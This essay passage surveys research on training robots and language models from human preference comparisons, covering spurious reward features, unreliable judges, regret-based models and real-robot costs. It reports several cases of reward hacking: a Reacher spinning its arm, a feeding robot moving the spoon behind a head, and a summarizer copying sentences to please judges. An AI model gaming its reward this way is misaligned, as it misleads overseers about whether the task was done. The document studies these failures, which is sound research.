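The Reacher folded up its arm and spun. Its reward model received 13 numbers, eight of which were irrelevant to the true reward, including the speeds of the two joints. In the recordings, faster joints happened to go with slightly higher rewards, so the model learned to predict slightly more reward for speed. The policy then spun the arm much faster than in any recording, which made the predicted reward for speed large. The Reacher did much better when the researchers removed the irrelevant numbers, and worse the more of them they left in.

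In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving back, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant measurements could not correct this, because how far back the spoon was did matter to the task.

Leaving out relevant information also hurt performance. In a separate test on feeding, the success rate was 97% when the reward model received information about the food and 4% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The policy itself didn't need the information, since robots trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any measurements of the food.

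Itch scratching failed even when the reward model had all the relevant measurements and was trained on perfect answers. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model never learned this combination, and neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem. Adding one input indicating whether a scratch had happened improved the results drastically.

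This suggests that the Hopper's measurements helped not only because they were exact but also because they describe a backflip directly. The speed of the torso's rotation is one of the Hopper's eleven observations, and OpenAI's handwritten formula consists mainly of that number. A reward model for the flip can learn most of what it needs by identifying that one input.

Tien and colleagues also tested the Half-Cheetah. With 780 comparisons, it collected 47% as much true reward as a Half-Cheetah trained in the ordinary way. With 7,140 it collected 86%, but with 52,326 only 36%. In the last case, the learned reward scored the ordinarily trained robot higher than the robot trained on the learned reward. Training had therefore failed to find the behavior that the learned reward scored highest, so better comparisons might not have helped.

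It isn't clear why the Reacher failed here when it had worked in 2017. One difference is that Tien's group collected the comparisons before training the policy, but performance stayed poor even when they added new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds. The 2017 system also compared short clips and averaged three reward models, and either might have helped.

### A judge who rarely makes mistakes

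The researcher who judged the backflip presumably made few mistakes and didn't change standards halfway through.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested what happens with less reliable judges. Three of them had built PEBBLE, the system that taught a backflip with 50 answers, and the group used it here alongside an updated version of the 2017 method. They started with a program that always gave the right answer and added one flaw at a time:

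- A noisy judge chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it was often wrong about close pairs.
- A mistaken judge gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the pair.
- A short-sighted judge cared most about the end of a clip. Each step counted 0.9 times as much as the next, so a step ten steps earlier counted only 35% as much.
- One judge skipped pairs in which neither clip was any good, and another called a tie when the clips were nearly equal.

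The researchers ran each combination ten times on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Skipped pairs and ties did little harm, and on the four-legged robot they gave better results than perfect answers. Wrong answers often led to poor performance with both methods.

The simulated judges had a constant error rate, so they don't test the effect of fatigue, which seems likely to be a problem for a person answering hundreds of questions. A tired person might start out accurate and make more mistakes toward the end, when the clips are also harder to tell apart.

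Tien's group found that both wrong answers and skipped pairs made their policies much worse. In one test, fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong, yet results got worse as the researchers added more answers with the same error rate. *B-Pref* may have found a different effect from skipping because its judge got new pairs throughout training, whereas Tien's judge answered everything beforehand. In Tien's setup, skipping the bad pairs left the reward model with little information about bad movements.

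People make fewer mistakes when they can easily see the difference between two clips, and a flip looks very different from a fall. The 2017 system picked pairs on which its reward models disagreed, without considering whether a person could tell them apart. Two newer methods do consider this. *SENIOR* (2025) picks pairs with obvious movement in different directions, and reports learning faster and from fewer answers than five other methods on six simulated and four real robot-arm tasks. *DAPPER* (2025), which teaches four-legged robots to walk in a way that people like, takes clips from several policies instead of one and chooses pairs that people should be able to tell apart.

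### Good results and good decisions

The training method for the 2017 reward model relies on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues question this with two example clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the driver avoids a serious crash but scrapes the wall. Only the second car has been damaged, so the first clip has the higher total. Most people would probably still prefer the second, because the driver did the right thing and the car is now safe.

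The alternative they propose is that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior, which they call regret. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = value of the starting point − (total reward in the clip + value of the end point)

where the value of a point is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from there. In the task that costs 1 point per step, a learner five steps from the goal is at a point worth −5. If it takes two steps toward the goal, it loses 2 points and reaches a point worth −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, it also loses 2 points but ends up at a point worth −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the 2017 formula predicts that people will choose either one equally often. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it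 for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips and predicts that readers will favor the one with less regret.

To test this on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where they could lose money on rough roads and had to avoid sheep. They then compared pairs of short clips. After excluding workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

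They measured how well each formula predicted the answers, using the same kind of loss as in 2017. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, total reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57, which correspond very roughly to giving people's actual choices a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret was clearly the better predictor, though neither formula predicted individual answers well.

The choice of formula had a larger effect on behavior, and policies trained with the regret formula tended to do better. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the total-reward formula. Without it, the policy trained with that formula did worse than moving at random.

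The 2017 instructions probably reduced the problem, because they told judges to consider only events they saw in the clip. A judge who followed this rule would ignore the approaching wall. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that such guidance can work. The researchers trained people to judge by total reward or by regret, and also changed the wording of the question. The wording had a significant effect in only some of the settings tested.

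A problem like the brick wall could arise in a backflip if a clip ends just before the Hopper lands on its head. Nobody knows whether the judge would have chosen that clip for its fast rotation or rejected it for the coming crash. The Hopper still learned to flip, so any misreading of the judge's answers was not serious enough to prevent it. The movement repeats every few seconds, so a crash just after one clip ends will appear in others.

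### Free and safe practice

The simulator ran through the backflip policy's 70 hours of experience much faster than real time, and falls did no damage. A physical Hopper would need almost three days without a break to gather as much. The judge would wait an average of 4 minutes and 40 seconds between questions, so an hour of work would be spread over those three days. The robot would also have to withstand its first random movements.

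In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues tried to get around this with a real robot arm at DeepMind. They recorded everything the arm did on every task, which came to over 400 hours of video. For each new task, somebody first demonstrated it by remote control. People then watched recordings and drew a curve for each one, showing how close the robot was to the goal at every moment. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves and used it to score all the old recordings, so they could train a policy on them without moving the arm.

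With this method the arm learned to lift and stack objects and to plug in a USB key, and on some tasks it did better than people operating it by remote control. Reward hacking occurred here too, because the early reward models gave high scores to some unwanted behavior and policies learned to produce it. Each time this happened, someone had to draw new curves for those episodes, and the researchers typically repeated the cycle two or three times per task.

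The work also shows how little freedom a real robot may get. The gripper had to stay within a space 35 centimetres long, 35 wide and 15 high, it could turn only so far, and the system ended episodes early when safety required it. A robot can't discover a backflip under such restrictions. Cabi and colleagues add that drawing curves doesn't suit walking, which has no steady progress toward a goal, or tasks where varying the speed is important. Comparisons may therefore be better for the kind of movement taught in 2017.

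*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a Stanford paper, used comparisons on a real arm and avoided long trial and error. Its policy learns to reproduce recorded attempts, with the reward model's scores for each attempt as an input. After training, the researchers set that input to high scores to get behavior that scores well. They can then record new attempts, collect more comparisons and train again. This needs far less practice than the 2017 method, but it requires recordings that already contain useful behavior.

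*OHP-RL* (2026) describes a system that learns by trial and error on a real robot arm, with a person ready to take over when the arm does something undesirable. The system uses each intervention as evidence of what the person prefers. In one of its three tasks, the arm has to approach a bell from above and press it safely. Interventions make practice safer, but unlike the judge in the 2017 experiments, the person has to be present while the robot moves and able to steer it.

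### Few motors

The Hopper has three motors, and the Ant, the most complicated of the 2017 robots, has eight. A robot hand with jointed fingers can have twenty or more.

Additional motors make learning from comparisons harder in at least two ways. Random torques are less likely to produce a useful movement, so the judge may see nothing worth choosing. The reward model also receives more measurements, any of which could correlate by chance with the preferred clips. Tien's results with the Reacher show that a handful of irrelevant measurements can spoil a reward.

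The work on real arms didn't test finer control either. The Stanford arm used a spatula to move toast from a tray to a plate, and Cabi's arm handled a USB key, but both held things with a simple gripper. OpenAI's simulated hand might have tested finer control, but the published example shows a failure and includes no measurements.

### Cheap answers

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. At that rate, the 900 answers for the backflip would cost about $6.50. They concluded that further reducing the number of answers already offered less benefit, because computing cost about as much as the judges.

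DeepMind wrote in its post that the method needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons, and that this number had to come down before the method would be useful for real-world problems. The Register similarly wrote that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would require more feedback, which could become expensive.

In 2019, OpenAI researchers used about 60,000 human comparisons to teach GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize texts. That was 67 times as many as for the backflip, and each comparison required reading instead of watching a 1.5-second clip. Even with this much feedback, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text. The judges liked the results, but the researchers suspected that the judges were relying on simple rules of thumb, since it is easier to confirm that a copied sentence is accurate than a rewritten one.

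Amodei told The Register that judges might convey more in the same time if they could use language or point to the part of the screen that showed good behavior. Nine years later, the Stanford group's judges used language to name the qualities they were comparing.

### A familiar goal

Anyone who has seen a backflip can recognize one. OpenAI warned that its method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks right, and that people who don't understand a task well may give less helpful answers.

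Judging the Atari games already took some preparation. The preprint includes instructions for judges to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. Knox's group had people practice driving the van, then tested their understanding and discarded the answers of those who scored poorly. In both cases, people could learn what good behavior looked like in a few minutes.

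None of the 2017 tasks required judges to evaluate something that takes years to understand, such as a surgical technique or a bridge design. Someone without that knowledge couldn't tell from videos of two standing bridges which was closer to collapse. Knox and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their formula assumes that people recognize the best behavior when they see it, but the researchers expect this to be less true where people have less expertise.

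Amodei thought the method could be useful for driving, organizing events, writing and tech support, where it is hard to write a reward function. Most people can recognize a good result in these areas. But someone comparing two plans for an event may have to wait weeks to find out which was better, and by then many other things will have affected how the event went.
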